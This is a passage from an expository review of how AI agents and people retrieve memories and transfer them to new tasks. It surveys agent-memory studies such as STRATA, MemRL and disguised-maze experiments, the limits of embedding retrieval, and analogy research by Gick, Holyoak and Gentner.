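General lessons were unnecessary here. A list of the corrected actions, about 290 tokens long, gave success rates of 79.1% and 91.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the rates with a format that also listed each action's conditions and effects. When old and new tasks share most of their steps, a concrete procedure can be very useful, provided the agent can still execute it. The coding agent's tasks had much less in common, so it had mainly general habits to transfer.

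### When a lesson becomes too general

Making a memory more general can also remove the information about when it applies. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting has this effect. In ALFWorld, for example, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled an agent when it had to clean the object before putting it down.

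The same study tested two versions of an agent on a sequence of 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. One version wrote lessons from the current task alone. The other kept merging the lessons from all tasks so far. It finished 203 points behind the first and accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast.

Losing detail is not enough to make a memory general. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested the idea that distorted memories, like the strange replays in dreams, help a learner cope with new situations. An agent rewrote its records of 12 facts about a user, and in some conditions the researchers corrupted the details. With clean rewriting, the agent acted on 64% of the facts in similar tasks and 53% in different ones. Corruption lowered the figure for different tasks to between 36% and 44%. Without any rewriting, the agent used only 8% of the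 facts in either kind of task. The experiment used only three histories and their results varied widely, so it can't show precisely how much distortion hurts, but it found no benefit.

The best form of memory also depends on the type of work. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that none was best throughout. Methods that retrieve similar past cases ranked highest for using software tools, where the same calls recur, while stored strategies and workflows ranked highest for household tasks. Carrying memory from one setting to another helped more consistently between tool-use settings than between types of household task. Wang and colleagues suggest that different tools still require similar decisions, such as checking the current state and using one result to choose the next call.

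They also report that memory helps with hard questions and can hurt with easy ones. In a test of reusable knowledge, the model scored 52.1% on easy questions without memory and at most 50.0% with it. On hard questions, it scored 0.0% without memory and up to 13.0% with it. But the researchers had sorted the material into easy and hard groups by how well the model did without memory. This tends to put lucky results in the easy group and unlucky ones in the hard group, so part of the pattern could appear even if memory had no effect.

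### Similar memories for opposite goals

A past success can be in the right format and still lead an agent to do the opposite of what the new task requires. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of heating tin until it melts and cooling tin until it solidifies. The two descriptions share a material, a type of procedure and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings are close together. An agent that has to cool the tin may retrieve the instructions for heating it.

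Their clearest case of harm comes from Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory system. On a ScienceWorld task about finding a living thing, an agent without memory succeeded. Hermes retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another. Across the 23 ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 and 55.8 with the two models, while the agent without memory averaged 75.7 and 80.6.

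STRATA, the memory system that Zhu and colleagues built, has two defences against such errors. The first is to label each memory with its operation and its object, and to include these tags in the similarity score:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × words

The content and goal terms compare embeddings, and the last term measures shared vocabulary. The tag term is the number of tags the task and the memory share, divided by the total number of distinct tags across both.

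Suppose the agent has to cool tin, a task tagged "cool" and "tin". A memory of cooling tin gets the full 0.30 from the tag term. Memories of heating tin and of cooling lead each share one tag out of three and get 0.10, although the memory of cooling lead is much more useful. Their ranking then depends on the embeddings, which may give the memory that mentions tin a higher score. The tags therefore make the wrong recall less likely but don't rule it out.

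The second defence is a contrast link, which connects two memories of opposite operations. When the agent retrieves one, it also receives the other, with a warning not to confuse them. The agent can then notice that the heating procedure does the opposite of what the task requires, even if the search ranked it first.

Without contrast links, STRATA averaged 78.7 on ScienceWorld. Links that the researchers placed by hand raised this to 89.8, and links that a program added from a list of opposite operations raised it to 96.7. In ALFWorld, the corresponding scores were 89.5, 95.4 and 98.6. On a set of website tasks, which rarely involve opposite operations, the links added only 1.8 points in total. The benefit was largest where opposites were common, which supports the proposed explanation.

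Someone still has to tell the system which operations are opposites. The researchers listed two pairs: heat and cool, and create and delete. Neither pair is obviously related to finding a living thing, and they tested the links in STRATA, not in Hermes. The results show that warnings can help with known opposites, but not that warnings would have prevented the −100. ScienceWorld is also a small test, and both language models came from the same family.

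STRATA's results also complicate the idea that a memory's form matters more than the search. Its average across all tests fell from 75.3 to 59.3 when its search used only content embeddings, even though plain embedding search had worked best for the coding agent. The coding agent retrieved general advice, which is often harmless when it comes from the wrong task. STRATA also retrieves step-by-step procedures, which do more damage when they are wrong. Its full search also depends on the memory's form, because it can compare operations only if the system has stored them as labels.

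Negative transfer can get worse as the memory store grows. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that a system that retrieves whole trajectories returned more irrelevant ones as it learned more tasks, and showed severe negative transfer. *Memory Transfer Learning*, by contrast, found that a larger store of insights helped. A larger store is more likely to contain both a useful memory and a misleading near match, and how much harm the misleading one does when retrieved depends on whether the agent treats it as advice or as instructions.

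### Less similar memories, more correct answers

An agent can also keep a record of how useful each memory has been. *Spatial Memory Agent* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about the positions and movements of objects in images. After each practice question, a language model receives the correct answer and writes a short lesson. The system then tracks how often the agent answers correctly after retrieving that lesson.

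If a lesson has been retrieved n times and the answers earned a total reward of c, its reliability is

reliability = (λv₀ + c) / (λ + n)

v₀ is the starting value, and λ determines how much evidence is needed to move away from it. If v₀ is 0.5 and λ is 2, a lesson with one correct answer from one use has a reliability of 0.67, and a lesson with seven correct answers from eight uses has a reliability of 0.80, so the single success does not outrank the longer record.

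When given a new question, the system first discards lessons whose original questions are too different from it. It ranks the rest by a combination of similarity and reliability, and gives the model the top three. The researchers compared this system with MemP, which searches mainly by similarity. The memories it retrieved had a lower average similarity than MemP's (0.698 compared with 0.792), but its accuracy was higher (69.8% compared with 66.8%). Both differences appeared in all five sets of questions.

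So the closest memory was often not the most useful one. But the two systems also write their memories differently, so the three extra points don't measure the effect of the ranking alone. A lesson's reliability can also be high because the agent tends to retrieve it for easy questions. And because reliability is a single average over all uses, it doesn't show when a lesson works for one kind of question and fails for another.

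Similarity still helped on one set of questions, where removing the initial similarity filter reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 62.7%. This suggests using similarity to exclude dissimilar memories, then using past results to choose among the rest.

Lessons also transferred between sets of questions. On questions about where a robot could place objects, accuracy was 54.1% without memory, 61.7% with lessons from a different set, and 68.5% with lessons from the same set. The lessons are often general procedures, such as checking the available space before deciding whether an object fits. Like the coding habits, they transfer because the same check applies to many questions.

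### An old episode for a new purpose

In all these experiments, agents look for a past experience that was useful for a similar task. A memory may also contain information that had no use when the agent stored it. Rats that explore a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty can later hurry to food or water they had ignored. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something irrelevant to the current task that may help with a future one.

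Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks often fail to apply what they have learned to a changed task when they rely on their weights alone, and that episodic memory can help. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" can learn to say whom Plato taught and still be unable to say who taught Aristotle. With the sentence in its prompt, the same model can answer both questions. Training adjusts the weights for the training questions, while recalling an episode gives the model the original information to use for a different question.

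One experiment used 4,096 invented codes, each replacing 40 input symbols with other symbols. A transformer was trained on the full definition of every code and on encoding messages. For some codes, the training messages left out certain symbols. After training, the model could recite the definitions, and it could encode the omitted symbols when a definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it almost always failed on those symbols. It had learned the definitions and how to apply them, but could not combine the two.

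The researchers then trained and tested a version with "oracle retrieval", in which they chose at least one relevant training episode themselves and put it in the prompt with several irrelevant ones. This model encoded the omitted symbols very well. The same method worked for reversed facts about 1,000 invented entities. Neither adding only irrelevant episodes nor training the ordinary model on larger batches improved performance, so the benefit came from the content of the relevant episode.

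A maze experiment more closely resembled the one with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects, and during training the agent had to navigate to 15 of them. It often passed the other five, but they were never its goal. An agent given recalled episodes reached these five significantly more often than one without such episodes, though still much less often than it reached familiar goals. A long route to a new goal is probably harder to extract from a memory than a single fact.

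A model apparently has to learn to use information in its prompt before it can use recalled episodes in new ways. The reversal training included some documents that stated a fact in both directions, which gave the model practice in working out one part of a text from another. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy on new reversals was only about 12%, even with the right episode in the prompt. The model with the codes reached about 6% without comparable practice.

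Weights alone can also be enough if there are other clues. In a test with more natural text, a model could infer that eagles have wings from the association between eagles and other birds. The ordinary model did fairly well, and recall added little. When the researchers weakened such associations, both models did worse, and the advantage of recall became clearer but stayed small.

These experiments show that a model can use an episode retrieved from one task to solve another with a different answer, which it often could not do from its weights alone. But the episode and the new task still share obvious features, such as the name Aristotle, the label of a code or the identity of a maze. The model is using information about the same subject for a new purpose, so this is not the far transfer that a disguised maze requires.

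Oracle retrieval also removes the problem of finding the relevant episode, which Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left open. In the version of the maze experiment where the agent learned by imitating optimal routes, the researchers had to choose episodes that came from the right maze, included the right object, and also began at or near the agent's current position.

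## Learning which memories are relevant

Lampinen and colleagues picked the right episode for their model, but in Zheng and colleagues' disguised mazes, the agent has to learn which episode is right using only its rewards.

### The maze and its disguise

The task imitates the Morris water maze, in which a rat swims through cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a four-by-four grid. At each step it observes the three-by-three block of squares around it, which reveals only the walls and its own position. It also observes the context vector, the list of numbers that marks the maze. The agent receives a small penalty for every move and a reward for reaching the target. A trial ends when the agent reaches the target or runs out of steps.

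Training switches at random between two kinds of episode, each five trials long. In an explore episode, the agent enters a new maze and stays there for all five trials. In an exploit episode, the program picks one of five mazes that the agent has already explored for each trial. Zheng and colleagues measured excess steps, the number of steps the agent took beyond the shortest route to the target.

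In the simplest version, a maze has the same context vector in explore and exploit trials. In the disguised version, a maze that has the vector e in exploit trials has the vector We in explore trials, where W is a matrix, a fixed table of numbers that turns one vector into another. The target stays on the same square.

### An agent that learns its queries

The agent's short-term memory is a recurrent neural network, whose state at each step depends on its previous state and on the latest observation, action and reward. The agent stores this state as the value of each new episodic memory. It computes the key from its observation x with one function, k = f_k(x), and later computes a query with another, q = f_q(x).

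In the first experiment, both functions return the observation unchanged. In the other two experiments, each is a small neural network that the agent trains. An attention layer combines the recalled content with the current short-term state, and another network estimates the value of each of the four moves.

The agent learns which memories to recall from errors in its value estimates, without being told which memory was correct. It compares its estimate of a move's value with the reward that followed plus its estimate of later rewards. Training adjusts the networks, including those that produce queries and keys, to reduce the difference. A query function that finds the right maze leads to better estimates and shorter routes, so training favours it.

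Zheng and colleagues name the store after the hippocampus and the trained part after the prefrontal cortex. Their simulations show that this division of labour can work, but include no brain data.

### Matching, disguised and competing contexts

When the queries and keys were fixed, matching contexts helped the agent in mazes it had visited before, but episodic memory hurt it in new ones. Zheng and colleagues compare this harm to proactive interference, in which older memories make it harder for a person to learn something similar.

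The second experiment used the disguised mazes and compared three ways of choosing a memory. One agent used learned queries and keys, one searched with its raw observation, and one recalled a memory at random. The agent with learned queries and keys did significantly better than the other two on return visits. Since the store and the recall formula were otherwise the same, the improvement came from learning the queries and keys.

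In the third experiment, each maze had two targets. An extra number in the observation, the goal bit, indicated which target currently earned a reward. The maze's vector was W₁e when the agent explored for one goal and W₂e when it explored for the other. On its return, the agent saw e in both cases, so it had to use the same marker to retrieve different memories depending on the goal bit.

When the exploration trials for the two goals were interleaved, the agent learned to match its queries to the right keys for only one goal. The pairing for the other remained almost random, and even with twice the training time, the agent did worse than the agent with one goal. When the trials for each goal came in blocks, the agent learned both pairings and eventually performed as well as the agent with one goal.

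The advantage of training in blocks is surprising because neural networks usually learn better from interleaved tasks. Training on one task for a long time tends to overwrite what a network learned from another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zheng and colleagues attribute the advantage of blocks to short-term memory. Over several trials with one goal, the agent's short-term state builds up a clear record of one target. Constant switching between goals mixes two targets in that state, and the agent then stores the mixture.

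A clear record may also have made the queries easier to learn, since recalling the right memory helps little if its content is muddled. But blocking applied only to exploration. The goal still changed at random on return visits, so the agent kept practising recall for both goals, which may have protected it from forgetting. The experiment gives little reason to expect the same benefit from training an agent on one goal for weeks and then on another.

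Better recall also brought back the problem with exploration. In the blocked condition, excess steps in new mazes fell quickly at first and then rose towards the end of training. Zheng and colleagues attribute the rise to interference from episodic memories. Better recall can thus make an agent worse at exploring unless it also learns when to ignore its memories.

### Undoing a rotation

The two-memory store shows what a learned query does. Memory A has the key (1, 0) and memory B has the key (0, 1). When a quarter-turn disguised A's marker, a fixed query recalled B instead of A.

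Suppose training has produced a query function that turns every marker back by a quarter-turn, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). With β still at 5, the results are:

| Situation | Marker the agent sees | Learned query | Memory recalled | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rotated | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | A, weight 0.99 | Yes |
| B, rotated | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | B, weight 0.99 | Yes |
| B, original marker | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | A, weight 0.99 | No |

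The agent now recalls the right memory in both rotated mazes but fails in B's maze with its original marker, because it rotates every query. This problem doesn't arise in the disguised mazes of Zheng and colleagues. There, the marker has changed in the same way every time the agent returns to a maze, so the agent never has to decide whether to undo a change.

The correction can happen in either the query or the key. Transformers usually produce queries with one learned matrix and keys with another, as Gershman and colleagues describe, and the dot products depend only on the matrices' combined effect. In the mazes, the agent could turn the new marker into the old one when it makes a query, or undo the disguise earlier, when it makes the key.

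Training finds such a function by small adjustments. With two memories, the weight on A responds to a change in the query as follows:

∂w_A/∂q = β · w_A · w_B · (k_A − k_B)

If recalling A leads to better moves, training shifts the query towards A's key and away from B's. The shift is larger when the agent divides its weight more evenly between the two memories, because it scales with β · w_A · w_B. In the rotated maze, w_A starts at about 0.007, so this product is about 0.03. If both weights were 0.5, it would be 1.25. An agent that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong memory therefore gets a training signal nearly 40 times weaker than one that weights both equally. An untrained query network probably starts closer to equal weights.

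Once the agent has learned the rotation, it can apply it to mazes it was not trained on. Suppose a third maze has the marker (0.6, 0.8), which a quarter-turn disguises as (−0.8, 0.6). The learned function turns it back to (0.6, 0.8), and the agent finds the memory. An agent that had only memorised which disguised markers belonged to A and B would have no entry for the third maze.

### What has to stay the same

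To learn the rotation, the agent has to meet the same maze under both markers, often enough to discover how they correspond. If each marker has D numbers and the agent knows only that some matrix links the paired markers, it needs at least D independent pairs to determine that matrix. Markers of 100 numbers therefore require at least 100 pairs. Learning from reward will usually take many more, because the agent also has to work out which mazes belong together.

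To learn which memories are relevant, an agent also needs feedback that depends on recalling the right one. If it could easily find the target without memory, a poor query would barely affect its performance, and training would do little to improve the query.

Most importantly, the relation has to stay constant. If every maze had its own randomly chosen matrix, the pairs from earlier mazes would provide no information about the next maze. Zheng and colleagues used new contexts but kept the same W for every maze in the second experiment and the same two matrices throughout the third.

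This limits what we can conclude from the result about unfamiliar situations. Zheng and colleagues describe such contexts as "dissimilar to past experiences (or out-of-distribution)", but the disguised markers were dissimilar without being out-of-distribution, because the agent had practised on many mazes with the same disguise. They suggest that a more complicated algorithm could replace the matrix, but did not test this. A harder test would introduce a new matrix after training, show the agent a few pairs and measure whether it could use them to find other memories.

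The recalled answer is also easy to use, because the target has not moved in the disguised maze. The agent may need a new route from a new starting square, but it never has to change what it remembers about the target. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends checking whether success in a transfer test depends on answer overlap, since an agent that reproduces its nearest memory can appear to have learned something more general. Here the answers overlap completely, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to recall the right memory for a disguised maze, but not whether it could adapt that memory if the answer were different.

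### Learning which memories have paid off

An agent can also learn from reward which memories are useful without learning new queries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, present a system of this kind for language-model agents. Each memory has an embedding of the request that produced it, a record of what the agent did, and a utility Q. After the agent uses a memory and receives a reward r, the system updates the utility:

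Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α controls how far each result moves the estimate. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the agent succeeds with a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.6.

For a new request, the system keeps only the memories that pass a similarity threshold and ranks them by similarity and utility combined, much as Zhang and colleagues' system for spatial questions does with similarity and reliability. If no memory passes, the language model works without any. With its memory frozen after training, the system completed more unseen tasks than MemP, by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 5.8 on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

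This helps when several memories look relevant and some have been more useful than others. It would not solve the rotated maze, because the disguised marker has zero similarity to the correct key, so any positive similarity threshold would exclude the correct memory before the agent considered its utility.

Removing the threshold would not be enough. Memory A is right for one disguised marker and memory B for the other. If both mazes come up equally often, A and B are equally useful on average, so the agent can't choose between them using a single utility for each. A learned query can pick a different memory for each marker because it represents which memory goes with which marker.

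### Is far transfer only similarity?

Far transfer is arguably near transfer in a learned representation, because the agent solved the disguised mazes by changing only its queries and keys.

The mathematics supports a broad version of this argument. Gershman and colleagues note that a large class of similarity scores can be written as dot products in some vector space. With separate queries and keys, any finite table of scores can be written this way. If each memory's key has a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and the query lists the scores the memories should get, then each dot product equals the desired score.

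Even the step that undoes the rotation can take the form of recall, because a linear layer trained by gradient descent compares a new input with its past examples and computes a weighted sum over them. Suppose a layer that starts at zero has fully learned to turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The disguised third marker, (−0.8, 0.6), has dot products of 0.6 and 0.8 with the two training inputs, so the layer outputs 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.8), the original marker. These weights add up to 1.4, so unlike in softmax recall, the result can lie outside the range of any average of the examples.

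An argument that covers every possible score explains very little. In the construction with one position per memory, the query function has to work out how relevant every memory is before the search begins, and the search then reads off the answer. The query function therefore explains why the search finds relevant memories.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a comparable objection to similarity in 1972. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) summarizes his argument that any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. Calling John similar to Bill is therefore uninformative until someone specifies a respect, such as that both are keen chess players. Goodman thought that once the respect is known, the word "similar" adds almost nothing.

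In the disguised mazes, the learned query and key functions determine what counts as similar. Two markers count as similar if W turns one into the other. In the maze with two goals, the goal bit helps select between two kinds of similarity. Every version of the agent recalls the most similar memory, including the version that fails, so an explanation of why one version succeeds has to describe what its query function has learned.

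Medin and colleagues accept that similarity judgements must specify the respects in which things are compared, but think Goodman goes too far. Most judgements of similarity combine many properties, and how people combine them affects the result. A judgement based on several properties also supports further guesses. A hiker who notices that an unfamiliar snake resembles a rattlesnake in several ways has a reason to keep away, even without knowing which shared property matters. An agent with a good embedding can likewise benefit from shared features that nobody has listed.

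### Putting relations into an embedding

Learned similarity would be more convincing if it worked for relations less artificial than those in a matrix. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trained an embedding to place images close together when they share relations but not objects. For example, a row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a banana at successive stages of ripening, because both show something changing over time.

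Nguyen and colleagues first assembled 532 groups of images by hand, with the images in each group sharing a pattern. A vision-language model wrote one caption per group, using placeholders instead of object names, and people checked the captions. The researchers then trained a captioning model on these groups and used it to caption about 115,000 images. They trained the embedding to place each image close to its own caption and away from the captions of other images.

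Ordinary measures of image similarity are poor at matching images by the relations they depict. Nguyen and colleagues used each measure to find the closest match to an image, then had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how well the relations in the two images corresponded. CLIP, a widely used image embedding, scored highest among the existing measures, averaging 5.91. Networks that process only images remained inadequate even after further training, so the researchers built their embedding on a vision-language model, which can draw on general knowledge about processes such as burning and ripening.

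So an embedding can be trained on relations that people recognise, but the training again relied on paired experience, here groups of images that people had already judged to share a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a suitable caption was hard to write from one image alone. A picture of a butterfly at several stages of flight has many features that might matter, and the relevant pattern became obvious only beside other images that shared it.

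### When the respect depends on the pair

The main objection to the reduction is that an embedding represents each situation separately, before the agent knows what it will be compared with. If the relevant relation becomes clear only when two situations are compared, an embedding computed in advance may have left it out.

Medin and colleagues found this kind of dependence in people. They asked 24 students to list how the drawings in each pair were alike and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One shape, for instance, could be seen as having three prongs or four, depending on whether a bulge at the side counted. Students tended to describe it as three-pronged when it was paired with a clearly three-pronged shape and as four-pronged when it was paired with a four-pronged one. Across the ambiguous drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions matched the paired drawing's feature and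 4.86 matched the alternative.

With unambiguous drawings the pattern reversed, and students mostly mentioned features that distinguished the two. The experiment therefore shows that comparison helps determine how people read an ambiguous drawing, not that people can see anything in anything. Goodman described similarity as a chameleon. In response, Medin and colleagues call it "two yoked chameleons", because each item constrains how people interpret the other.

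Similarity judgments also depend on the available alternatives. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The first set probably drew attention to political systems, which at the time divided Austria and Sweden from Poland and Hungary, while the second probably drew attention to geography.

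The recall formula with fixed queries and keys cannot produce this reversal. The ratio of two weights is

w_i / w_j = exp(β · (s(q, kᵢ) − s(q, kⱼ)))

and no third memory appears in it. Replacing Poland with Norway would change the weights on Sweden and Hungary but leave their ratio the same. To reproduce the choices, the query would have to depend on the whole set of options as well as on Austria.

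A defender of learned similarity can reply that the embedding only needs better features. Suppose an agent has learned that a maze's target lies a quarter-turn clockwise from the entrance. That angle is the same in every rotated copy of the maze, so if the agent stores it instead of compass directions, the memory remains correct and the agent doesn't need to learn W.

But if the next maze is a mirror image, the target lies a quarter-turn anticlockwise, and the stored angle leads the agent to the wrong side. Storing the angle without its direction would cover both cases but leave the agent with two places to search. The choice of features determines in advance which changes the agent can ignore. An agent that examined both mazes together could use other landmarks to tell whether the new one was rotated or reflected, then transfer the target's location accordingly. Explicit matching procedures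 are meant to make this kind of comparison.

A fixed embedding also has a limited capacity, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose a store has n items and every possible set of k items must be retrievable by some query. If each relevant item must score at least 2γ higher than each irrelevant one, and all vectors have length 1, the embedding needs at least

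d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items. The proof allows any query vector whatsoever, so no amount of training on the query side can get around it. With a million items, sets of 100 and a γ of 0.1, the minimum is 425 dimensions.

An agent can need many more dimensions than the formula's minimum. To retrieve every possible pair from 100 items, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but Weller and colleagues needed more than 18 even when they optimised the vectors directly for the test. For retrieving a single memory from a million, the minimum is only 6. The limit therefore matters most when an agent has to combine many memories in unpredictable ways. It matters little in the disguised maze, where the agent needs only one memory and the difficulty is knowing which one.

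Weller and colleagues suggest alternatives such as a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and a stored item together before scoring the match. It can therefore, in principle, detect a relation that applies only to that pair. This could still be called similarity, since a transformer compares attention queries and keys at every layer, but these queries and keys depend on both texts, so the agent can no longer compute the keys once and store them.

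This comparison takes much more computation than an embedding search. An agent with 500,000 memories would have to run the network 500,000 times for each new situation, whereas an embedding search computes one query and compares it with stored keys. A common compromise is to select a short list by embedding and run the network only on those memories, but this can't recover a relevant memory that the first search missed because it looked different on the surface.

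## How people remember and use analogies

People also overlook memories that look nothing like their current problem, even when those memories contain the solution. Psychologists have studied this mainly through analogies, which are comparisons between situations that share relations but not surface features.

### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known experiments use a puzzle that Karl Duncker described in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength is high only where they meet.

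Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general sends small groups down different roads to reach the fortress at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, and the small groups to the weak rays. This is a mapping, an assignment of the things in one situation to those in another that preserves their relations.

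The mapping is imperfect, because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the surrounding tissue, and nothing in the tumour problem corresponds to the roads. Still, 76% of the students who could reread the story and were told to try using it found the solution, compared with 8% of those who had no story. With a version in which the general divides his troops for a parade, the figure was 49%. The general divides his troops the same way in both versions, so students apparently also benefited when his problem resembled the doctor's.

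The story also narrowed the students' thinking. Of those who hadn't read it, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, but only 2% of those who had read it did so. People can also transfer a bad solution by analogy. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the tumour problem. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading the radiation over time doesn't work, because the rays still affect the tumour and the tissue equally.

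### What the hint shows

In these experiments, the students knew the story might be useful. Gick and Holyoak then had students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, in what seemed to be a separate memory experiment. When told that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without this hint, only 3 of 15 did, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the analogy.

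The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling an average of 32.1 and 33.5 of its 43 statements. The hint didn't reveal which story was relevant or how to use it. The students without the hint had therefore stored what they needed and presumably could have used it, but they didn't apply it to the problem. This resembles the two-memory store, where the right memory was intact but the disguised marker failed to retrieve it.

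According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), researchers now commonly study retrieval by comparing groups with and without a hint. The hint usually improves performance, which indicates that retrieval matters and that people have trouble doing it unaided. Bauernschmidt replicated the effect in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Pedone (2001) reports that in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, typically about 10% of people solved the problem without a story and 30% solved it with a very dissimilar one. Roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

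A hint makes the search much easier because someone who has just memorised three stories can try each in turn, which would be impractical with a lifetime of memories. The high success rate after a hint therefore shows that people can apply a distant analogy, but not that they could find one in ordinary life if they thought to look.

People can also remember a story and still fail to notice that it is relevant. In another experiment, 20 students started on the tumour problem, stopped to read the fortress story and write it down from memory, and then returned to the problem. Two solved it before reading the story, and seven more solved it after returning to it. Another six solved it only after a hint, even though they had just written the story down from memory.

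### Which stories come to mind

Gick and Holyoak's experiments used a single target problem and did not separate the kinds of similarity that might bring a story to mind. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) separated them using sets of short stories. In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla but misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla realises he wants feathers and gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

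In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 original stories and 12 unrelated ones. A week later they read 20 new stories, each matching one of the originals, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Separate groups rated pairs of stories from 1 to 5, either for overall similarity or for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict the second story from the first.

| New story | What it shares with the original | Original recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
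|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who has shot and missed, and he promises peace | Characters, events and causes | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| A country offers computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed, and the neighbour promises peace | Events and causes | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for peace, and he later shoots her | Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
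| A country sells a neighbour a computer in return for peace, and the neighbour later attacks | Events | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

People remembered stories largely by their surface features, but judged the soundness of a match by the relations the stories shared. Replacing the characters reduced recall from 56% to 12% but hardly affected soundness. Changing the causes reduced soundness from 4.41 to 2.70, while recall stayed almost the same. Across the 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between soundness and recall was 0.008.

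The similarity ratings also followed the relations more than the characters. People judged that the story about the two countries was more similar to Karla's than the one in which the eagle is shot was, yet stories of the first kind reminded them of the original less than a quarter as often. If people recall by similarity, it must be a different similarity from the one they see when both stories are in front of them. This complicates the view that far transfer is only similarity in a better representation, because people apparently have a representation that captures the relations but don't search their memories with it.

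Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus also tested whether students had stored the causes in the stories or only the characters and events. A week after reading the originals, a new group chose between two versions with similar characters, only one of which kept the original's causes. They chose that version 82% of the time, so they had stored the causes. Another group chose between two versions with different characters and picked the one with the original's causes only 55% of the time, no better than chance. The second group seems to have stored the causes too but been unable to recall them without familiar characters as a cue.

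Shared characters and objects can prompt recall even when nothing else matches. In a third experiment, people recalled 17% of the original stories when only the characters and objects matched, compared with 7% when the new story was an analogy.

Shared relations also help recall to some extent. In the first experiment, people recalled 44% of the original stories when given analogies and 25% when given stories that shared only events, so shared causes helped. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus also describe a study by Holyoak and Koh in which surface features and relations had about equal influence on whether people spontaneously used an earlier story, but only relations affected whether they could then apply it. Surface similarity can also mislead people's judgement. Stephen Reed found that students sometimes rated a superficially similar mathematics problem as more useful than an analogous one,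 perhaps because they didn't know enough mathematics to see the analogy.

Relying on surface features can cause negative transfer. Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each through a different story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Compared with test problems that had unfamiliar stories, people did better when the story resembled the one used to teach the right principle and worse when it resembled one used to teach a wrong principle.

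Searching by surface features may still be a sensible default. Things that look alike usually work alike, and anything that looks like a tiger should bring tigers to mind quickly. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus add that a memory as large as a person's might return far too many matches if it searched by relations. Their computer model of these results first searches crudely by content, then compares the relations in the few stories it finds.

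### How comparison produces a schema

If people remember a story by its surface features, one remedy is to store its relations without those features, as a schema. The schema for the fortress story might be to send several weak forces along different paths to the same point when a strong force along one path would do harm.

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to form a schema from one story by having them summarise it or by stating the principle for them. Needham and Begg (1991) report that people still rarely transferred the principle without a hint, even when they had it in words or in a diagram. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that reading two analogous stories instead of one raised the share of people who solved the tumour problem, both before a hint and in total.

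But the effect was fragile. Needham and Begg note that another team found no spontaneous transfer from two stories when a new experimenter presented the tumour problem in a different ink and typeface. Catrambone and Holyoak found that three stories helped more than one only if people made specific comparisons between them.

Comparison seems to work by drawing attention to what the examples have in common. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) illustrate this with cigarettes and time bombs. People who describe a cigarette on its own mention its paper and tobacco, but those who compare it with a time bomb notice that both do their damage after seeming harmless for a while.

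There are two explanations for why comparing examples helps later. The learner may store the schema, which then matches new situations better than either example would. Or comparison may change how the learner represents new situations, without leaving a schema in memory. The second explanation can't account for better recall of experiences from before the comparison, because those memories were stored in their old form. A schema could help the learner recall them if it were used as the query.

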